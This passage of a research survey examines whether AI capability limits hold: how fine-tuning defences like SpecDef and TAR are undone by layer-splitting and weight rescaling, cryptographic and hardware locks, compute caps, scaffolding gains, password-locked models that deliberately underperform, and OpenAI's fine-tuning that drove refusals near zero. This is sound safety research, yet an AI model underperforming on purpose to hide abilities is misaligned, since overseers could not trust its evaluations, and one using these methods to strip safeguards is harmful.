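The defences did slow the attack down. At the highest learning rate, the attack took 10 steps on the unprotected Llama model and 66 on the one protected by TAR, which is still very few. The result for filtering is harder to interpret because O'Brien and colleagues trained their own, weaker network from scratch, so it should be compared with their unfiltered model. At the second-highest learning rate, the filtered model was still at 47.6 percent after 510 steps, while the nine other defences failed within 70.

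### Undoing the slowdown

Rosati and colleagues then proved that an informed attacker can undo SpecDef and similar methods. Suppose a network has $n$ layers and the largest singular value in any of them is $M$. The attacker can replace each layer with $k$ layers that together do the same thing, so that no singular value exceeds $M^{1/k}$. This takes at most $(k-1)n$ extra layers. If $M$ is a million and $k$ is 3, the largest singular value falls to 100, because $100 \times 100 \times 100$ is a million.

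This favours the attacker, because the model's size grows in proportion to $k$, but the defender has to square $M$ to make the attacker double $k$. If $M$ is a trillion, the attacker must replace each original layer with six to keep the largest singular value at 100.

The team applied SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million weights and then reversed its effect. SpecDef more than doubled the model's size. Undoing it made the model larger again, by a factor of about 4 for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 for a million and 10 for 10 million. In the last case, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes. On the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the team tested the attack on only one protected layer because they lacked the computing power for more.

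A companion theorem shows why the attack applies beyond SpecDef. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the steps between layers don't greatly magnify signals or their rates of change. Under those conditions, the only way for a defender to raise the curvature without limit is to change the weight matrices, and an attacker can find the large singular values there and split them up. To do this, the attacker has to understand the defence and be able to train a larger model.

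Rosati and colleagues say their results provably rule out controlling the speed of training as a path to security, which is somewhat broader than what the theorems prove. The theorems don't cover a defence that causes a large but limited delay in some other way, and the case against local traps and distant starting points rests partly on experience with ordinary networks. The theorem about splitting layers guarantees smaller singular values, but the evidence that fast training returns comes from experiments.

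Rosati and colleagues distinguish between a "safety" setting, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and a "security" setting, where somebody is. SpecDef could stop a company from accidentally removing a model's refusals, if the company didn't need to fine-tune the model at all. It would deter only adversaries with little skill or computing power. For stronger guarantees, they suggest looking to methods such as encryption and special hardware.

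### Why missing information isn't enough

Rescaling can't supply knowledge that a model never had, but removing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved this even for complete removal, which Deeb and Roger had defined as zero mutual information between a model's weights and the forgotten answers.

One example is a model with a single weight. The input $x$ is either −1 or +1, and the correct answer is the same as the input. The model outputs $ax$, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$. The output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. The weight doesn't depend on the attacker's examples, so it contains no information about them either. The attacker's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which has a gradient of −1 at $a = 0$. One step with a learning rate of 1 takes $a$ to 1, and the model is then right every time.

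Recovery is immediate because the input already contains what the task needs, and the model only has to learn to pass it on. A language model trained without virology may also be quick to retrain if it has learned most of the relevant concepts from ordinary biology. The example rules out any general guarantee based on mutual information alone, because such a guarantee would have to cover this model too. It doesn't show that real filtered models are this easy to teach.

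Two models with no information can also behave very differently under the same attack. Suppose a model with weights $a$ and $b$ outputs $abx$. The output is always 0 at both $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. One gradient step takes the first model to $(1, 1)$ and a perfect score, but gradient descent never moves the second because every gradient is zero. The second model isn't secure either, because an attacker can set $b$ to 1 by hand and then take the same step.

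The team built a larger version from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They froze the model and added an output section for sorting news stories into four categories, with part of it set to zero so it gave no information about the category. They then trained only the zeroed part. In the fastest version, accuracy typically reached 70 percent after one update. Scaling another part down to a fiftieth of its size raised the typical number of updates to 306, although both versions gave identical outputs at release. Raising the learning rate to match would have cancelled the delay exactly.

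The order of training can affect recovery too. In another one-weight model, a single harmful example contributes to the weight, and later harmless examples shrink that contribution without erasing it. If the harmful example comes early, the model starts retraining further from the harmful answer, but anyone who reads the weight's sign can still recover the answer exactly. The difference in recovery time can be tiny. With 100 examples, learning rates of 0.1 and a loss threshold of 0.01, recovery takes 19 steps if the harmful example came first and 18 if it came last. In two experiments on Pythia-160M, recovery also tended to be faster when the target data came later in training.

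### Does this overturn the filtering results?

Rosati and colleagues applied the same idea to the *Deep Ignorance* models, with and without filtering. Each attention head has two weight tables that affect the output only through their product. As with $a$ and $b$, someone can enlarge one and shrink the other without changing what the model does.

They fine-tuned four versions for 293 updates on WMDP-Bio questions, keeping 100 other questions for testing. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over three runs.

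| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

After rescaling, the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model the other way made it learn more slowly than the original filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance found by O'Brien and colleagues is "simply" an artefact of how the weights represent the model.

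The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A high score on the training questions may come from memorising them, so the held-out questions are a better test of recovered knowledge. Rescaling closed about three fifths of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the held-out questions, leaving a gap of 6 points. Both the gain and the remaining gap are imprecise because there were only 100 held-out questions.

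The comparison is also uneven because the team rescaled only the filtered model to learn faster. By their own definition, resistance depends on the fastest attack, so they should have compared both models in their fastest form. Rescaling the unfiltered model too might have put it ahead again. They used one simple optimiser at one learning rate, although rescaling acts much like changing the learning rate for some of the weights. Their attack, 293 updates on test questions, was also very different from the roughly 10,000 steps on scientific papers that O'Brien and colleagues used. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget".

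A separate experiment gives some support to the general point. The team trained a very small language model to forget the difference between two news categories. The model then took 280 steps to relearn it, while a rescaled copy with identical outputs took only 25. Both figures are the best of three learning rates. However, there was only one run of each, and both models did best at the highest rate tried, so the original might have relearned faster at a higher one.

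The reanalysis does show that a comparison using one fixed attack can fail to distinguish a lack of knowledge from an inconvenient arrangement of weights. It doesn't change the result of the earlier test with unrelated Wikipedia text, which restored knowledge after circuit breaking but not after filtering. A difference in learning speed doesn't easily explain that result. As of early December 2026, O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

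### What a guarantee would have to bound

A useful proof would have to bound the progress an attacker can make at every step of every permitted attack. Measurements at release aren't enough, because the gradients and the model's internal features change during training. Existing theorems more often give the opposite guarantee, that training will succeed within a certain number of steps.

Some bounds on fine-tuning exist, but they cover short runs. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) estimates the chance that a model will forget particular facts while someone trains an adapter. In 34,256 checks, models never forgot a fact that the paper's most complete bound certified as safe. But the runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps, and the formal guarantee applies to a linear approximation of the model. A simpler version of the bound failed for some facts when that approximation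 was inaccurate. Certifying that a model would be slow to recover a capability would require a similar guarantee that holds for thousands of steps, even when someone chooses the training method to break it.

The certificate would also have to hold for the equivalent form of the model that retrains fastest, among those an attacker can easily produce. If an attacker can rescale the weights in a few seconds, a bound that applies only to the weights as released is of little use. The certificate would likewise have to hold across learning rates and optimisers, since changing them takes almost no effort.

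Finally, the guarantee would have to cover the attacker's computation as well as the number of updates. An attacker who already has an unrestricted model of the same design can copy its weights over the protected ones in a single update. Finding those weights is the hard part, so a strong guarantee would have to rule out any procedure, gradient-based or not, that finds them with little computation. Modern cryptography offers guarantees of this general kind, based on assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

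## Can architecture, cryptography, hardware or compute limits set a ceiling?

The design of a model's network, a cryptographic lock on its weights, the chip that runs it, and a cap on the computation used to train it can each limit its capabilities, regardless of what it has learned. But none of these sets a firm ceiling for a model whose weights are public.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

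Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, through a fixed number of layers, before generating the next token. A longer input increases the computation within each layer but not the number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming the numbers inside the network get longer only with the logarithm of the input length. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are switched on. If standard conjectures about computation hold, one pass can't always solve systems of linear equations or tell whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once.

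A simpler example is following a shell game with five cups, where each move rearranges the cups. To find the final order, a network can combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 128 moves and 10 rounds for 1,024, so a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few once there are enough moves. The standard conjectures imply that there is no shortcut, but nobody has proved this.

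He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a version of this problem with 60 possible results. Without intermediate steps, the networks did well on short lists of moves, but their accuracy fell towards chance on long ones. Networks with more layers could handle longer lists before they failed.

The theorem applies only to inputs above a certain length, and it doesn't give that length for a real model. It also rules out only perfect solutions, so a model might still get most cases right. Most importantly, it doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output.

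### Letting the model write things down

A model that writes out its reasoning runs the whole network again for every token, and each pass can use the tokens written so far. In the shell game, it can write down the order of the cups after each move. Four-layer networks that kept such a record solved the game at every length He and colleagues tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased the record before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance.

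*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much the extra steps add. They add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the shell game. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time.

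Their proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one action of the machine, so a computation of $t$ steps takes $t$ tokens. The network determines what is at a given tape position by finding the last token that recorded writing there. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered network, and shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical.

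Real models do rely on their written steps. When He et al. erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights before the models answered competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the reasoning, but shuffling the sentences did not lower it.

A developer could try to use the one-pass limit as a ceiling by releasing a model that answers immediately. But anyone with the weights can let the model write more before it answers, perhaps after some fine-tuning to help it use the extra steps. A company that keeps the weights private and runs the model itself could enforce the limit, though the model would also be worse at harmless mathematics and programming. The limit would do little to keep the model from giving facts about a virus, because recalling a fact doesn't take a long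 computation.

### How much fits in the weights

A limit on storage seems more promising for facts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random sequences, which a model can only memorise because they contain no patterns. The amount memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while the training text of one such model takes up around 7 terabytes.

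Models usually store less than this. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

These limits restrict how much information a model can store in total, but not which subjects that information covers. Suppose a dangerous subject consists of a million facts of 100 bits each. At 2 bits per weight, storing them takes 50 million weights, or 0.7 percent of a model with 7 billion. An attacker could make room by overwriting other information, add more weights, or put the facts in the prompt.

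Small models also keep getting better at tasks that depend less on stored facts. According to *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), the number of weights needed for a given level of performance halves about every three months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested whether this holds for obscure facts, using questions such as the year an institution was founded. If any of 500 years is plausible, storing the answer takes about 9 bits, and better reasoning can't reduce that. Across 100 open-weight models, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicted a rise of 1.29 points.

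Li accepts that reasoning and following instructions take fewer weights every year, but the rate is uncertain. In Li's example, a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-weight one from 2023 on general tests. That is a tenfold reduction in three years, whereas halving the number of weights every three months would reduce it about 4,000-fold. Either way, a cap on size doesn't hold ability at a fixed level. Epoch AI estimates that models small enough to run on one gaming chip costing under $2,500 match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests.

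### A claimed wall at 19 to 31 steps

Written reasoning would not remove the ceiling if long reasoning always broke down after a certain number of steps. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, argues that it does break down, at a depth that depends only on a model's number of layers $L$ and its width $w$ (the number of values it carries for each token). Guo writes of this horizon that "no amount of training moves it".

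Guo argues that small errors grow as each step builds on the last. To model this growth, Guo assumes that two sources of error inside the attention mechanism are roughly independent, that a simple approximation captures their effect, and that every layer amplifies errors by about the same amount. For the main result on fine-tuning, Guo also assumes, without proof, that a model uses only a small part of its internal capacity for any one task.

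Guo tested 12 models with up to 13 billion weights, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, on addition, checking proofs and finding a path through a grid. Their accuracy broke down after 19 to 30 steps, and Guo fitted the formula

$$d^* \approx 2.74\,\ln L\,\sqrt{\ln w}.$$

For a Llama-2 model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this gives 27.4, close to the measured 26 to 28. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and a width of 768, it gives 17.5. The thesis lists that prediction as 19.5, much closer to the measured 19 to 20, so the fit looks better than it is.

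A bigger problem is that the thesis defines depth as the number of written steps times the number of layers, but appears to count only steps in its measurements, so they don't test the quantity in the theorem. By the thesis's definition, a single step of the 32-layer model already has a depth of 32, which is beyond the model's horizon of 27. The theorem also contains constants that nobody has worked out, so it can't predict a figure such as 27. The thesis gets that figure by fitting a different formula to the data.

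The shell-game results from He and colleagues count against the general claim. Guo's formula gives a four-layer network a horizon of about 11 steps, even at a width of 4,096, yet He and colleagues' small four-layer networks were still accurate after 128 steps. Each step in the shell game is simple, and Guo's assumptions may not fit that task. In that case, though, the horizon depends on the task and the training as well as the architecture. The thesis is better read as a measurement of where some older models became unreliable. It also excludes tools. Guo recommends handing longer problems to outside software, and an attacker could do the same.

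### Tying useful output to permission

Cryptography offers a different kind of limit, in which the model has the capability but works properly only with its owner's permission. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", sets out what this would take for a model that people download and run themselves. Its main purpose is to let developers charge for such models and enforce conditions of use.

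For each input $x$, the user sends the owner a short code $h(x)$ computed from it. If the owner agrees, the owner uses a secret key $k$ to produce a permission token,

$$p_x = \sigma(h(x), k).$$

The protected model gives nearly the same output as the original when it receives $x$ with the right token, and a poor output otherwise. A token for one input doesn't work for another.

The hard part is stopping the user from removing the check. If the program first checks the token and then runs an ordinary model, anyone who can read the program can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check so entangled with the model's computation that removing it would take as many resources as retraining the model from scratch.

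They proved this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is very hard to understand. The "indistinguishability" kind guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. This kind still requires far too much computation to use on a large language model. Ordinary software obfuscation requires little computation but has no proof of security, and a skilled attacker may be able to reverse it.

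Even perfect obfuscation has limits. Cheng and colleagues proved that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. Such an adversary could collect enough answers to reconstruct what the model does. With a limited number of queries, the risk depends on how many there are. In their setting, an adversary can learn to imitate the model to within an average squared error $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, after

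$$N \ge C\,\frac{D + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

authorised answers. Here $D$ measures how complicated the family of possible models is, and $C$ is a constant. Halving the error takes up to four times as many answers. The owner therefore has to ration answers, even to paying customers.

With ideal obfuscation, a user could copy the file but couldn't read the weights, run the model usefully without permission or fine-tune it in the ordinary way. The user could still supply documents with an authorised prompt, or train another model on the answers. Privacy also conflicts with safety. If $h(x)$ hides the prompt, a hospital can keep its records private, but the model's owner can't see whether a request is about making a weapon.

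Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, is another way to hide the weights. The user runs the encrypted model, and only the owner can decrypt the result. Cheng and colleagues estimate that this makes the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take between 3 hours and 12 days.

OML 1.0, the version that was built, trains the model to give secret responses to secret prompts, so that an inspector can recognise the model when someone offers it to the public without permission. If a company fails to get authorisation for 10 percent of its queries, an inspector who sends 44 secret prompts will catch it about 99 percent of the time. But OML 1.0 doesn't lock anything, so anyone can read and retrain the weights, and an inspector can't query a copy that somebody runs in private.

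### Keeping the weights inside hardware

Secure hardware is closer to practical use. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents. The developer distributes encrypted weights, and the enclave decrypts them only after checking that the user has permission. The enclave also produces a signed statement of which software it is running, so the developer can withhold the key from an altered version.

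While a secure enclave works, the person who has the machine can't read the weights, run a copy elsewhere or retrain the model without the developer's approval. They can still write better prompts, connect the model to other software and use its answers to train a different model. Cheng and colleagues point out that users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's protection against leaks through side channels, such as timing or power use. In their 2024 assessment, enclaves were ready on ordinary processors but not on the graphics chips that large models need, because of a shortage of products rather than a limit in principle.

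An enclave has to keep the weights secret for as long as the model is dangerous, because if anyone published a single copy, everyone else could use it without having to break an enclave themselves.

If a model's weights were fixed in a chip's circuits, no one could retrain the model in place, by accident or on purpose. Ordinary chips store weights in rewritable memory, but here the wiring would represent them, so changing them would mean manufacturing a new chip.

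Fixing a model's weights in a chip may not prevent fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, because adapters leave the original weights unchanged. If the chip lets users read and alter the values passing between layers, they could compute an adapter's corrections on a second chip. A chip that only accepts and outputs text would block this, though users could still pass its answers to another model. Someone with the right laboratory equipment might also read the weights from the circuits. If the same model is available as a file, an attacker can fine-tune the file instead.

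### Capping the computation used in training

Some policy proposals cap training itself, because locks on one model don't stop anyone from training another. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes compute thresholds above which a developer would have to report a training run, submit to monitoring or, in some proposals, forgo the run.

At roughly 6 operations per weight per token, training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes

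$$6 \times (1.0 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.7 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{25}$$

operations. Suppose a law prohibits runs larger than this. Inspectors could look for the big clusters of chips that such runs normally need. But developers may be able to spread training over many smaller sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends registering clusters above a certain speed or amount of memory, along with tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers.

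A cap on computation doesn't restrict what subject a model is trained on. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained, with 3 billion weights, took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, well under a thousandth of this cap. Extending an existing model also takes little computation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent as much as pretraining, and thresholds on training don't count the extra computation that a model uses while it answers. Distillation from a stronger model can also keep a new one below the threshold.

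### How better methods erode a cap

Even without such loopholes, a fixed compute cap allows more capable models every year, because developers find better algorithms and better data. Anson Ho's February 2026 post for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

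Other estimates vary widely. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a gain of 2 to 6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 times from the falling price of running open models. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at how quickly developers reach a capability that some model already has.

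The table shows how long a cap would keep a capability out of reach if the yearly gain stayed constant. One column is for a capability that now takes 10 times the computation the cap allows, and the other is for one that takes 100 times.

| Yearly gain | 10 times the cap | 100 times the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
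| 50× | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

To hold capability constant, the government would have to keep lowering the cap. If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 10²² within three years. A training run of that size would use less than half the computation that O'Brien and colleagues used for one of their models, and would cost about $34,000 at $5 per chip-hour. Inspectors would then have to monitor universities and small companies.

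A cap on training computation would still slow progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. With efficiency also improving tenfold a year, an unrestricted developer's effective computation grows fiftyfold a year. Over two years, that is a 2,500-fold increase, compared with 100-fold for a developer held at a fixed cap, who gains only from efficiency.

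The efficiency gains might also shrink under a cap. Ho thinks much of the measured gain comes from better data, including data generated by stronger models. If nobody could train stronger models, that source of gains would eventually be used up. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* points out that researchers also need computation to test new algorithms.

Some improvements also help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain (about 1.3 times a year) for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold (about 2.7 times a year) for the field as a whole. A very low cap might therefore lose its effect slowly, but runs of 10¹⁶ operations are less than a millionth the size of O'Brien and colleagues'. Ho also warns that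 the study extrapolates far from small experiments to reach its conclusions about large runs.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If a dangerous model took 10²⁵ operations to train today, and that number fell tenfold each year, it would reach what the chip can complete in a year after about three and a half years. If it fell threefold each year, that would take a little over seven years. Both estimates leave out faster chips, which would shorten the time, and the limited memory of a single chip, which could lengthen it.

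## How far can a model improve without being retrained?

A model with frozen weights can still become much more capable. Its results depend on the prompt, the tools it can use, the software that runs it and the time it has to reason. Anyone who holds the weights can change all of these. An attacker may also be able to bypass a limited model by asking an AI agent to build a substitute or by training another model on a stronger model's answers.

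### Converting gains into training compute

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, because five points on a mathematics test may take much more ability than five points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked instead how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

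$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

$C$ is the computation used to train the model, and $C'$ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the enhancement. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40 percent on a test, and 55 percent with a search engine. If a model without the search engine would need 5 × 10²⁴ training operations to reach 55 percent, the gain, $C'/C$, is 5.

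Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other papers' results instead of running experiments, and these results often gave only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computation, so the gain from using tools was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. The table gives some of their other estimates.

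| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training computation) | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a web browser | over 13, answering questions | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9, many tests | none | 10× |
| Agent software (LATS) | over 10, programming | none | about 80× |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained verifier | over 26, mathematics | about 0.05% | 200× |

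Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, meaning that they improved a model's result on a test as much as training it with more than 5 times the computation would. But a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computation. For example, learning to use a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic but improves little else.

How much a model improves without retraining can also depend on its size, as can the gain from better training algorithms. Reasoning step by step usually helps larger models more, so estimates based on 2023 models may not hold for current ones.

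### The same model in different set-ups

Calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of computation, which outsiders rarely have for leading systems. The newer measurements below therefore give gains in points on a test.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models with a far larger budget than usual. The models could process more tokens, summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the highest in common use to this larger one.

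| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
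| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied a lot between models. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their limits are unknown. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate them more than it underestimated older models.

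On most of the tests, a task counted as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. This overstates the results for a user who can't tell which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. The overstatement is less of a concern for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked.

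*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a hypothesis that computation at the time of use can replace training computation one for one, so a model trained with half as much computation would do equally well if given twice as much when used. The HealthBench results don't fit this as a general rule, because a budget more than 600 times larger hardly changed the scores.

The software around a model also affects how well it performs. An agent needs a program, known as a scaffold or harness, that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and decides what goes into each prompt. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points when runs affected by a software fault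 were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. The difference for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

With the faulty runs excluded, Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from its software on the harder questions. This went against Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their software. The comparison is imperfect because the simplest program also had a different web tool from the other two.

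Much larger differences appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second version uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

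| Reasoning effort | Standard software | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The better set-up also cost less, at $17,332 instead of $26,098 for the maximum setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold improvement from the same two features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technology news site The Decoder, that model's official score had been 7.8 percent because the standard software discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it uses one set-up for all companies so that comparisons are fair. This is sensible for ranking models, but it doesn't reliably show the most a model can do.

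A weak model can also improve when a stronger one writes its scaffold, the software around it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini without changing its weights. On one platform its score rose by 0.31, compared with 0.17 when it built its own scaffold. Some of the best scaffolds exploited regularities in the test and used ordinary code for part of the reasoning, so the gain may not carry over to other work.

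Fine-tuning doesn't always reproduce what a scaffold adds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to work without their scaffolds, but models of the same size still performed worse than the originals did with scaffolds. Larger models, simpler scaffolds and longer written reasoning narrowed or closed the gap, which fits the theory that writing out steps lets a transformer solve problems it can't solve in a single pass. A test of a model's limits should therefore combine fine-tuning with a good scaffold.

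### Models locked with a password

A low score reflects what a model did in one set-up, so it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. To claim an upper bound, a developer has to try seriously to raise the score and fail. But the attempt may have been poor, and for an ordinary model nobody knows the true limit to check the result against.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained a strong model on two sets of examples:

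$$D_{lock} = \{(x,\ \pi^{weak}(x))\}\ \cup\ \{(pwd + x + pwd,\ \pi^{strong}(x))\}.$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $\pi^{weak}(x)$ is a much weaker model's answer, $\pi^{strong}(x)$ is a good answer and $pwd$ is the password. After this training, the model answers well if the password surrounds the problem and otherwise imitates the weak model. In the programming version, a model with 7 billion weights and no password wrote code about as badly as a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password, and compared the model's score with its score when it had the password.

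Fine-tuning on correct answers worked with very few examples. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration often restored most of the ability. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a page of code. Demonstrations in one subject also tended to restore ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

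The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a mediocre model supplied them, the locked model outperformed it but often stayed well below its own hidden level of ability. This is a problem for testing systems that are better than any available source of demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations, often recovered most of the ability, but only if the locked model already answered correctly some of the time. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model was so bad that there were few correct answers to reward.

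Greenblatt and colleagues worried that a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually shallow, so they also trained very small models that had the lock from the start. Unlocking these took 2 to 4 times as much data, which was still not much. However, none of the locks included a defence against fine-tuning. A model protected by a method such as TAR could resist a weak attempt to unlock it and look as if it lacked the ability.

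Later work has confirmed that a few examples can be enough. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) edits a model's activations instead of its weights. This method matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It needed only two to five pairs of recorded activations to find the direction along which a model withheld its ability. A 2025 comparison had concluded that editing activations didn't work for this purpose, so an elicitation method that fails may only need improvement. Fine-tuning was still the most widely adopted method as of November 2026, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

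These experiments all concern abilities that the model already had. As with unlearning, if a supposedly limited model recovers an ability from a handful of examples, that suggests the ability was still there. But a model that still fails after a handful of examples may learn the subject from a few thousand, and the password experiments can't show what extra tools would add.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

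Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find the upper limit of the model's capabilities in biology and hacking by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in both (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, August 2025). The researchers assumed an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

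The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general ability. For biology, they continued the training with a web browser and specialist data. For hacking, they trained the model on 264 competition exercises with access to a computer terminal and the web.

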